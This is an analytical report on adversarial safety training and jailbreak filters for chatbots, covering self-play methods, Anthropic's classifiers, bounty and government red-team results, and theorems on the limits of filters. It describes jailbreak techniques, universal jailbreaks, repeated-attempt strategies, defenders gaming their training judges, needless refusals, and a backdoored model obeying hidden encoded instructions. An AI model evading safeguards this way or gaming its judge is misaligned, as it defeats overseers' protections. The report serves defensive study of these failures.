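A model can also lower its attack success rate by refusing more prompts of every kind, including harmless ones. After training, Qwen2.5-7B refused only slightly more harmless prompts. WildJailbreak includes harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, and the share that the model answered fell from 99.2% to 97.9% with Self-RedTeam, from 99.2% to 96.8% with MAGIC and from 100% to 94.4% with AdvGame.

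The share fell much further for AdvGame on Llama 3.1 8B, from 98.8% to 69.9%. But on XSTest, whose harmless prompts contain alarming words, it rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. AdvGame's developers attribute the fall to the Llama attacker, which was worse at making harmless requests look like jailbreaks and so gave the defender less practice in recognising them. They suggest adding such requests to the training data.

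The models mostly kept their general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed with any of the methods. But Self-RedTeam lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, from 74.3% to 68.4%. With MAGIC, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AlpacaEval 2, which rates answers to ordinary requests, fell from 38.1% to 31.0%. AdvGame raised both of its models' scores on Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder requests. Its Qwen model rose from 55.5% to 61.3% on that test but fell from 68.1% to 64.5% on a set of reasoning problems.

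### Attackers that adapt

Automated attacks such as PAIR, TAP and GCG keep revising their prompts against the model they are attacking, so they can exploit its particular weaknesses in a way that fixed prompts can't. The table shows how often these attacks succeeded with HarmBench requests on Qwen2.5-7B before and after training, with each attack limited to a single turn.

| Attack | *MAGIC* | AdvGame |
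|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 44.4% → 25.3% | 45.0% → 7.2% |
| TAP | 63.8% → 35.6% | 48.8% → 10.0% |
| GCG | 43.9% → 11.3% | 61.6% → 25.3% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% → 24.4% | not reported |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% → 54.7% | not reported |

AdvGame did well against PAIR and TAP, which write readable prompts, as AdvGame's own attacker does. It did less well against GCG, whose prompts are often unreadable. AdvGame's developers deliberately left such prompts out of training and suggest that separate filters could catch them.

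*MAGIC*'s defender still failed on more than half of the requests under AutoDAN-Turbo. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no such training, failed on 35.0%, but it did worse than *MAGIC*'s defender against the other attacks that both faced. The attacks were brief, with only three rounds for PAIR and TAP, so a more persistent attacker might well succeed more often.

*MAGIC* describes its game as gradually settling into an equilibrium, based on a test that paired attackers and defenders from different stages of training. Later attackers had increasing difficulty making progress. In a separate test on 600 requests, the trained attacker succeeded against the original Qwen2.5-7B 58.0% of the time, compared with 37.3% for an untrained attacker. Against *MAGIC*'s own defender, the trained attacker succeeded 9.0% of the time and the untrained one 10.5%. The defender had learned to beat its training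 partner, but that isn't enough to show an equilibrium, which would require it to withstand TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo as well.

### Multi-turn attacks

Self-RedTeam and *MAGIC* were both tested against X-Teaming, an automated multi-turn attack that makes ten attempts at each harmful request. In these tests, each attempt could last up to three turns. The attack succeeds on a request if any of the ten attempts works.

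Liu and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam lowered this rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 88% to 80%. They tested 50 requests, so the difference is only four, too few to rule out chance. The 3-billion-parameter model improved more, from 88% to 62%, and the 14-billion-parameter model went from 76% to 66%.

*MAGIC* reports that attacks succeeded on 135 of 158 requests (85.4%), down from 150 (94.9%). The drop is unlikely to be chance, but attacks still succeeded on most requests. The share of individual attempts that succeeded fell from 50.7% to 43.0%. AdvGame's published tests are all single-turn.

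The theorems describe a game that ends after one prompt and one response. In the tabular setting, a "prompt" could be a whole conversation so far, and a defender at equilibrium would respond safely to that too. But Self-RedTeam's defender was trained only on single prompts, and a real network has to generalise from those to conversations. The attacker's 80% success rate shows that little of the safety in the theorem carried over to the trained network.

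### Why the same model gets different scores

Liu and colleagues released their Qwen models, and the *MAGIC* and AdvGame papers both report tests of the 7-billion-parameter one. Its results differ considerably across the three papers.

| Test of Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-7B | Liu and colleagues | *MAGIC* | AdvGame's developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, fixed prompts | 27.8% → 16.1% | 36.3% → 23.7% | 31.6% → 16.8% |
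| WildJailbreak | 86.4% → 48.9% | 70.1% → 44.2% | 69.6% → 41.1% |
| DAN | 39.0% → 22.2% | 32.7% → 32.3% | 36.3% → 36.3% |
| WildGuardTest | 30.3% → 17.9% | 36.5% → 25.5% | 38.6% → 22.0% |
| PAIR | 30.5% → 18.5% | 44.4% → 31.9% | 45.0% → 37.2% |

Part of the difference comes from the judge, since even the untrained model's score on WildJailbreak ranges from 69.6% to 86.4%. The attack settings also differ. *MAGIC*, for instance, uses a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write PAIR's prompts, and its multi-turn test uses a larger attacker and more requests than Liu and colleagues' test.

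The trained model may also differ. Liu and colleagues average their main figures over three training runs, while the other groups tested the single version available to them. Runs can vary a lot. Across eight saved versions of a Llama model whose refusals had been removed before training, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak averaged 24.0%, with a spread of 8.1 points either way.

AdvGame's developers also had to train their own Llama version of Self-RedTeam, using the published code. The resulting model was more cautious than the one in the original paper. It answered 72.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts instead of 93.6%, and its attack success rate on that benchmark was 11.5% instead of 21.4%.

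The groups that ran these tests have an interest in making their own competing methods look better, but their results still confirm that Self-RedTeam improves safety on most single-turn tests. For the released 7-billion-parameter model, the exception is DAN, where neither group found a meaningful improvement. The Llama version that AdvGame's developers trained themselves did improve on DAN, from 49.3% to 32.3%. *MAGIC* also reports a small multi-turn improvement for Self-RedTeam, from 94.9% to 89.9%, but almost none per attempt (50.7% before training and 50.4% after).

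### What causes the gains

To check whether these improvements came from the learning attacker, as the theorems about a two-player contest would suggest, each group removed parts of its method and trained again. AdvGame's results on Qwen2.5-7B were as follows.

| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no AdvGame training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
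| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each response separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No model averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training against an attacker that never improved still gave the defender nearly all of its gain on HarmBench and about 87% of its gain on WildJailbreak. The way the judge compared responses and the use of averaging both mattered more than whether the attacker improved. In the full method, versions of the attacker and defender that use a running average of their recent weights generate the training texts, which keeps both players from reacting too sharply to the latest update.

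This loosely resembles the averaging that makes no-regret methods converge, but AdvGame averages weights instead of strategies. Averaging also doesn't always help. With a different training algorithm, GRPO, which learns from numerical scores, writing the texts with averaged weights raised AdvGame's attack success rate on HarmBench from 14.9% to 33.6%.

In *MAGIC*, the learning attacker has a different effect. The defender was safer on eight of nine tests with harmful prompts when the attacker was frozen than when it learned, but also less helpful. The table again shows results for Qwen2.5-7B.

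| Version of *MAGIC* | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 33.7% |
| No attacker, plain prompts only | 2.4% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 34.5% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 23.5% |
| Full method | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 33.2% |

The model trained on plain requests, with no attacker, had the lowest attack success rate. (A summary table in *MAGIC* gives its rate as 12.7%, the same as for the model trained against a frozen attacker, which may be a copying error.) But this model refused about half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, apparently because it had learned to treat the style of a jailbreak as a sign of harm. So the main benefit of training against a learning attacker was fewer needless refusals. Comparing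 the models at the same refusal rate would make it easier to tell whether a learning attacker also improves safety.

Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam, in which the attacker learns, with training on a fixed set of attacks. Both included the same practice on ordinary answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, training on fixed attacks lowered the WildJailbreak rate from 86.4% to 56.6%, while Self-RedTeam lowered it to 48.9%. The two versions were nearly equal on HarmBench, at 15.9% and 16.1%. The learning attacker helped more with the 14-billion-parameter model, where the WildJailbreak rate was 37.2%, compared with 50.5% for fixed attacks.

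Training on ordinary answers affected some test results more than the attacker did. Without that training, Self-RedTeam's rate on DAN was 5.8% instead of 22.2%, but its AlpacaEval 2 score was 20.7% instead of 34.9%. The finished model is a compromise between safety and the quality of ordinary conversation, which the theorem doesn't address.

Some methods that don't train an attacker model achieve similar or better safety. The AdvGame paper reports tests of two of them, which alter or retrain a model's internal representations, on a slightly older Llama model. HarmBench attacks succeeded against them 7.0% and 7.3% of the time, compared with 7.4% for AdvGame, and DAN attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time, compared with 42.0%. AdvGame was more useful. It answered 88.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 62.0% and 82.4% for the other two, and scored about twice as high on Arena-Hard.

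### Overfitting to the judge

A defender can earn high rewards by becoming safer or by exploiting its judge's errors. The second happened in AdvGame when the judge scored each response separately. Training rewards rose above those of the full method, but GPT-4o rated the resulting model less safe. Replacing the 32-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one also raised rewards, which AdvGame interprets as a sign of the same problem. The full method's low attack success rates are more convincing because they come from GPT-4o rather than the training judge.

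Liu and colleagues argue that Self-RedTeam's gains are not an artefact of WildGuard. Their best evidence comes from a second model, trained with Qwen3Guard as the judge. When WildGuard scored both models, the second did better on 8 of 11 measures, although it had never trained on WildGuard's verdicts. The gains against PAIR and multi-turn attacks were measured with judges other than WildGuard.

Their third argument, based on improvements on benchmarks with predefined labels, such as DAN and XSTest, is weaker. Those labels describe the prompts, so a classifier still has to decide whether each response is harmful or a refusal. The improvement on DAN also disappeared when the other groups tested the released 7-billion-parameter model with different judges.

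The most troubling comparison is in *MAGIC*, which tested Qwen2.5-7B on 320 plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, before and after training. Before training, GPT-4o classified 25.6% of the responses as harmful and Qwen3Guard classified 24.1%. After training, 1.9% (6 responses) were harmful according to Qwen3Guard, which was also the judge during training, but 13.4% (43 responses) in the tests that used GPT-4o.

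*MAGIC* attributes such gaps to GPT-4o's finer and stricter 0-to-5 scoring, but strictness alone doesn't explain why the two judges agreed so closely before training. Overfitting to Qwen3Guard would explain the change, but Self-RedTeam's released model, which was trained with WildGuard, shows a similar gap (4.7% and 19.4%). The two filters may miss the same kinds of harmful responses, which both defenders learned to produce, or the two sets of tests may have differed in some other way. Having people label the responses the judges disagree on would help settle the question.

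## What changes when a trained filter is deployed?

A game-theoretic guarantee holds in deployment only if the game describes deployment correctly. The theorems so far assume a fixed definition of harm and a judge that applies it accurately, a known set of possible texts, a single prompt and response, a known mix of harmful and harmless traffic, and an attacker who stops learning when training stops. Deployment breaks each of these assumptions to some degree, so even a filter that had reached its equilibrium could fail.

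The best evidence of what changes at deployment comes from filters that protect commercial chatbots. None of the convergence theorems covers these filters, so the filters' results don't test the theorems. But any trained filter depends on the same assumptions as the theorems, and the results show how badly each assumption fails in practice.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trains its filters from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. A language model without safety training generates harmful and harmless examples for the items on the list. The examples are then translated and reworded, and a model given descriptions of known jailbreaks generates new attacks to add to the training data. The first generation of filters used one classifier to check prompts and another to check responses.

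Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Participants had to get answers to ten questions, each scoring at least half as high for relevant detail as an unprotected model's answer. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six.

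The prototype was too strict to use, since it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version, for chemical weapons only, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the language model alone. But the human testers, who spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, never attacked this version with the low refusal rate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

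*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. A linear probe, which is a tiny classifier that reads the main model's internal activations, checks all traffic and adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block. In about 1,736 hours of attacks, testers found one "high-risk vulnerability", meaning an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. No attack worked on all eight questions.

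The table compares this final system with three earlier ones that Cunningham and colleagues tested in a similar way. Compute use is relative to the previous generation's.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and response together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
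| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system clearly needs much less computation, adding only about 1% according to Anthropic. The gain in robustness is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. If the final system were no better than the previous generation, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur about 15% of the time. Pooling the three newer systems gives stronger evidence. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce such a difference from the previous generation less than 5% of the time. Both calculations treat attempts as independent, but one person's attempts build on each other. The questions and bounties also changed between tests.

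Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%, but the drop is about a third when compared with the previous-generation filters in the table. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that outside experts found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

### When the definition of harm moves

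Every theorem about filters in the earlier sections assumes that each text has a correct label that never changes. The correct labels can change for Anthropic's cybersecurity filters on Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. Anthropic sorts requests into prohibited uses, high-risk dual uses, low-risk dual uses and benign uses, and says that it may revise these categories. Helping to find a software vulnerability counts as high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find it, and as low-risk if they can. The same request can therefore move from high-risk to low-risk when a competitor releases a better model.

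Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks works the same way. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before then would have rated as severe, but the same output today would rate zero because every scanner already detects it.

The label can also depend on who is asking. A security professional hired to break into a company's network may send the same request as a criminal. A filter given only the text can at best estimate the probability of harm, as the DuoGuard filter does when harmful and harmless seeds lead to the same text. Anthropic intends to block high-risk dual uses for everyone until it has better ways to identify legitimate users. It also adds a "safety margin" by blocking some requests that are probably benign, and it made this margin larger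 for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it knowingly accepted many false positives in biology, on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic. It reduced the disruption to users by sending blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them outright. This resembles the fallback that the safety theorems for language models rely on. If a false alarm disrupts the user little, the operator can set a much stricter threshold. This works only if the weaker model is safe for the request, either because it refuses or because it doesn't know enough to help.

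### When the judge is wrong

Judges cause problems in deployment tests as well as in training. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to score answers against a list of expected details, and found that the most successful testers had mainly exploited this grader instead of defeating the filters. Some got answers that scored well because they were very long, and many high-scoring answers were probably much less useful than their scores suggested. The test may therefore have overstated how much dangerous information got out, though Sharma and colleagues accept that the grader could also score answers too low.

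One report in the same test looked like a universal jailbreak but turned out to be the result of a software error. The response filter had correctly flagged the harmful text, but the system sent the user up to 128 more tokens before it stopped. A theorem about a filter's decisions does not guarantee that the surrounding software acts on them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI found a universal jailbreak, and OpenAI then updated its safeguards. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, AISI couldn't check how well the final version held up because the version it received had a configuration problem.

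### Texts outside the training set

The tabular setting doesn't cover how well a filter generalises to texts it hasn't seen. Sharma and colleagues tested this by keeping some kinds of rewriting out of training. The later version blocked more than 95% of the 5,681 jailbreak attempts in their held-out set. Robustness improved with larger classifiers, more training data and more varied rewriting in that data. This is good evidence that a filter can generalise beyond the particular attacks it has seen.

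But the researchers who built the filter also chose what to hold out, and outsiders search more widely. When Cunningham and colleagues did further human testing on the previous-generation filters, they found four jailbreaks that worked on all the target questions. Finding one took 27 hours on average. They traced the failures to two broad classes of attack that the filters weren't equipped to catch.

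Protection also varies by subject. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that jailbreaks are often much easier to find outside biological misuse, the area where developers have concentrated their efforts. Even within one category, some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. An attacker needs only one such gap, which an average block rate can hide.

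Upgrading the main model also changes the set of relevant texts, because a more capable model can understand prompts that a smaller filter can't. An upgrade can therefore weaken a filter that hasn't changed. In AISI's data, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them.

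### Conversations and unfinished responses

The games in earlier sections end after one text or one response, but harm can depend on several messages together. A filter that checks prompts and responses separately may flag neither. Cunningham and colleagues therefore switched to a classifier that checks each response together with the conversation that led to it. Testers found vulnerabilities in it at about half the previous rate, but they found only two, so chance could explain the difference. The change also increased computation by half, so they then developed two-stage systems that need less.

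Commercial chatbots also show responses as they generate them, so a filter has to classify a response before it is complete. Suppose two responses begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful. If the training data label whole responses, the filter's best prediction during that paragraph is a 50% chance of harm, by the same reasoning as for DuoGuard's best response. A filter that predicted this would either interrupt many harmless answers or need a very high threshold.

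Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by changing how much each position in the text counts during training. Let $\bar z_t$ be the probe's score at token $t$, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and $\ell_t$ the loss from using that score to predict the label of the whole exchange. They minimise

$$\sum_t w_t\,\ell_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}},$$

with $\tau=1$. A token with a score of 4 then counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score at almost no cost, as long as it gives a high score once the response turns harmful. In a harmless response, any confident alarm gets a large weight and a large penalty. The averaging prevents a spike on a single token from stopping a response. In tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attacks, leaving out either the averaging or the weighting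 made the probe less robust.

Long tasks also make false alarms more likely. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 39% of harmless tasks that take 500 steps. A rate that barely affects ordinary conversation could make a filter impractical for software agents, which carry out long tasks on their own.

### When harmful requests are rare

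Benchmarks for filters often contain about as many harmful texts as harmless ones, but harmful requests are usually rare in real traffic. Even if the filter's error rates stay the same, a text it flags is then less likely to be harmful than one it flags on the benchmark.

Suppose that 100 of a million requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. It blocks 95 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the blocked requests are harmful. In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful, the detection rate is $d$ and the false alarm rate is $f$, the harmful share of blocked requests is

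$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

The same filter gives very different results as the mix of traffic changes.

| Harmful requests per million | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
|---|---|
| 500,000 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 90.6% |
| 1,000 | 48.7% |
| 100 | 8.7% |
| 10 | 0.9% |

Catching all 100 harmful requests would raise the share of flagged requests that are harmful only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 16%. This is one reason to use two stages. If the first stage sends 5.5% of traffic to a more accurate classifier and keeps nearly all the harmful requests, the harmful share rises from 1 in 10,000 in all traffic to about 1 in 550 in the traffic that reaches the second stage.

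A judge's errors also matter more when harm is rare. Suppose an operator uses a judge to label live traffic and measure what share of harmful requests the filter misses. If the judge wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless requests as harmful, it adds about 1,000 false cases to the 100 real ones. A perfect filter would then seem to miss 91% of harmful requests, even though the same judge might score very well on a balanced benchmark.

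An operator can't fully control the false alarm rate by testing in advance, because it depends on the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds to give a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For the two-stage system, this was the rate of the second classifier on its own. On Anthropic's own traffic, the first three systems had refusal rates between 0.036% and 0.073%. The rate fell in this case, by nearly a factor of three for the two-stage system.

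The false-alarm rate can also be low on average but high for some users. The 2025 filters caused noticeably more false alarms on chemistry questions than on other traffic. A version covering all four types of weapon refused about 1.74% of traffic, more than four times the increase caused by the version for chemical weapons alone.

The filter can also change the share of users who are attackers. Attackers may leave a well-defended service for a weaker one, or arrive in large numbers after someone publishes a jailbreak. In the model of Dritsoula and colleagues, the best filter depends on that share, so a threshold set for last month's share may no longer be the right one.

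### Repeated attempts

A block rate measured on single attempts makes a filter look stronger than it is against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt gets through with probability $q$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

With $q=5\%$, fifty attempts succeed at least once with probability $1-0.95^{50}$, or 92%.

The security company Gray Swan publishes single-attempt jailbreak success rates for current models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. When attacks sought help with chemical weapons, one attempt had a 1.4% chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. If attempts were independent, the probability that at least one of fifty would succeed would be 51% for the first model and 95% for the second. The real figures could be higher or lower,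 because attempts are rarely independent.

Repetition is less effective than the formula suggests because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose that attempts on half of all requests succeed 10% of the time, and attempts on the other half never succeed. The average is still 5%, but for a randomly chosen request, the chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds is only 50%. Real questions also vary in difficulty. In the test by Sharma and colleagues, attackers succeeded on the easiest question in more than 30 reports and on the hardest in only four. The multi-turn results for *MAGIC* in the previous section show the size of the effect. Single attempts succeeded 43.0% of the time, so if attempts were independent, ten would break 99.6% of requests. The measured figure was 85.4%.

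Resending the same text also doesn't help against a filter that always gives the same text the same verdict. The formula applies only if something varies between attempts, such as the wording or the random sampling of the model's response.

An attacker who studies each failure is more likely to succeed on the next attempt, and one who finds a text that gets past the filter can reuse it until the operator notices. After that first success, the chance of success per attempt can be close to 100%, whatever the average was before.

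Operators can limit the number of attempts by closing accounts. If an account closes after three blocked attempts, an attacker with a 5% chance of success on each attempt has a 14% chance of succeeding before losing it. But a determined attacker may open other accounts, and innocent users can lose theirs. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests has about an 8% chance of being blocked at least three times. The risk could be much higher for a chemist, whose questions resemble one another and the forbidden ones.

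Assuming independence can also make a defence look too strong when an attacker needs several successes. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the value of their filters with a multi-step process in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for ten steps is only 0.6%. But if a technique that works on one step usually works on the others, the chance could be close to 60%. This is why their tests concentrate on universal jailbreaks. They acknowledge that independence is a simplification and present the model only as an illustration.

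### Attackers who keep learning

If training reached an exact equilibrium and every new attack was among those the game allowed, an attacker who kept learning would gain nothing. Nobody has shown that a production filter meets either condition, and expert testers keep finding ways past these filters. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. In February 2026, it announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

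The newest filters in mid-2026 had the same problem. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test, including multi-step agent tasks. It again found universal jailbreaks when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's July release, as Kahn (2026) reported in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'*. These often took only hours to develop, although OpenAI had given the testers access that ordinary users don't have. OpenAI said it had reproduced and mitigated the specific jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

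Fable 5's cybersecurity filters failed more publicly. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, and researchers at Amazon found a way around the filters within days. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that complying meant disabling it for all customers. Anthropic later described what the technique had allowed as routine defensive work, so the dispute was partly about what counts as harm.

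Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This is an improvement, but the figure measures the filter just after the operator's move, when the catch rate in the small game was highest. A more informative test would give skilled attackers time to respond to the new classifier. Stanislav Fort, an AI security executive whom Kahn quotes, makes a similar point about the GPT-5.6 fixes, which he says block specific attacks but not the whole category.

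Each new round can also increase false alarms. After users complained about a different set of Fable 5 safeguards, covering the development of advanced language models, the company told Fortune (2026) that people might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers to counter new threats. In game terms, the operator responds to each attack by moving the boundary, and the filter then flags some harmless texts.

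### How much harder attacks have become

Filters can be useful even if they can be broken, and there is good evidence that they have made attacks harder. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first with a publicly known technique. The second required a new technique and more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. The comparison covers only two models, in one of the most heavily defended areas, and AISI found other recent models that could still be broken with basic jailbreaks.

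Independent tests in July 2026 found a similar divide. The research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably and get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks in this test. AISI had already found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, so the same model can resist one team and fail against another that has more time, skill or access.

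These measurements show how hard a filter is to break, but not how much damage a break could do. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a rating system that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed in November 2026. The system grades a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Unlike a single attack success rate, a shared scale like this would help distinguish a filter that fails often on minor requests from one that fails rarely but on the most dangerous ones.

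The extra effort matters most while few models have the dangerous ability. AISI notes that the cost of building a model with a given ability has fallen quickly, so others will eventually offer it with weaker safeguards. Users who download a model's weights can switch off any separate filter. AISI thinks strong defences on the most capable and widely used models can delay easy, widespread misuse, giving governments and others time to prepare.

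## Can any filter be perfect?

Several theorems show that no filter of a certain kind can avoid some faults, so better training can't fix them, even if it could fix all the failures described so far. Each theorem covers a particular kind of filter and a particular definition of harm, and most rule out less than their papers' titles suggest.

### Rules that no algorithm can apply

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) work out when a model's outputs can have a perfect filter, one that blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one. They define a policy as a set of forbidden texts. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can correctly determine, for any text and in finitely many steps, whether the policy forbids it. A ban on the word "bomb" is decidable because an algorithm can read to the end of the text and check for the word.

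Whether a program violates a ban on ever deleting the user's files is undecidable. Consider a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and deletes the files if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. To decide whether the ban covers this program, a filter would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture. Running the program for a year without a deletion doesn't settle the question, because it may still delete the files later. Other programs can be written to delete the files when any given computation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish.

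The main theorem is that if a model can produce every finite text, a perfect filter exists exactly when the policy is decidable. If an algorithm decides the policy, that algorithm is the filter. Conversely, given a perfect filter, one can classify any text by searching through prompts and random seeds until the model produces it, and then checking whether the filter blocks it. If the policy is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, since a list of exceptions could correct any finite number. A filter that blocks every forbidden text must then also block infinitely many permitted ones.

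Randomising helped the operator in the small game, but it doesn't help when the policy is undecidable. Any filter that tosses coins is then wrong at least half the time on some output. Otherwise, an algorithm could decide the policy by computing the filter's more likely verdict, which would always be right. Also, if a policy forbids infinitely many texts, no general algorithm can determine from a filter's code whether the filter misses any of them.

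*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) showed that no filter can reliably judge every program by what it does. Amer and colleagues extend this result to other policies and identify cases where a perfect filter is possible.

| Policy | Can a perfect filter exist? |
|---|---|
| No phrases from a fixed list | Yes |
| No false statements of arithmetic | No |
| No false statements of arithmetic that uses only addition | Yes |
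| No programs that ever perform a harmful action | No |
| No programs that perform a harmful action within a fixed number of steps | Yes |
| No messages that lead to harm, for a reader who carries out any program exactly | No |
| Any policy, if outputs have a maximum length | Yes |

The last row covers real chatbots, whose outputs have a maximum length. Only finitely many texts are possible, so a list could store the right verdict for each. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and texts of 512 tokens, the list would need about $10^{2300}$ entries. A much smaller perfect filter might exist for a particular system, because the theorem only rules out a general method that produces the right filter for every length limit. The result about readers is also narrower than it looks, since people don't carry out arbitrary programs exactly. Amer and colleagues stress that they have not proved a theorem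 about persuasion.

### Infinitely many mistakes can still be rare

Amer and colleagues point out that their theorem sets no positive lower bound on a filter's average error. For any distribution of outputs, some finite set of texts accounts for more than 99.9% of the probability. A filter can store the right verdict for each text in this set and block everything else. It then lets no forbidden text through and wrongly blocks a permitted text less than 0.1% of the time. Such a filter exists for every policy, but if the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can build the filter for every finite set. As with DuoGuard's average loss, a low average error doesn't protect against someone who chooses the texts, whether or not the policy is decidable.

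Perfect enforcement may also be possible later, while a program is running. A monitor that observes all of the program's actions and can stop each one in time doesn't need to predict whether the program will delete files, because it can wait until the program tries. Such a monitor can block any definite list of harmful actions. But if the harm is giving someone a forbidden text, the monitor has to classify the text first and faces the same problem as a filter.

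### Prompts that a fast filter can't recognise

The decidability theorem puts no limit on how long a filter may take. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that have to work much faster than the model they protect. Its main theorem concerns filters that read only the prompt.

The theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which encrypt a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computation. Making a puzzle is quick, but solving it takes about $t$ steps that must be done in order, so extra processors don't help. Nobody has proved that secure puzzles of this kind exist, so the proof assumes that a well-known candidate from 1996 is secure.

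The theorem applies to any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, such as ordinary questions from a chatbot's users. It states that for any such source, there exist a language model and a second source of prompts that make the model produce harmful outputs, and no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. Roughly, each prompt from the second source looks ordinary but contains an encoded instruction. The model has time to decode it, but a faster filter cannot distinguish the encoding from the random variation in ordinary text.

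A fast filter must therefore flag prompts from both sources at almost the same rate. If it blocks 95% of the disguised prompts, it also blocks about 95% of the harmless ones. If it blocks only 0.1% of the harmless ones, it catches about 0.1% of the disguised ones.

The theorem fixes the model and the second source first, and together they defeat every fast filter, including one whose designer knows exactly how both work. Retraining the filter can't help unless it also becomes slower. But the theorem only proves that such a model exists, which is much weaker than proving the result for every model. Ball and colleagues build theirs for the proof by modifying an existing model so that it looks for sealed instructions and obeys them. On harmless prompts, it almost always behaves like the original.

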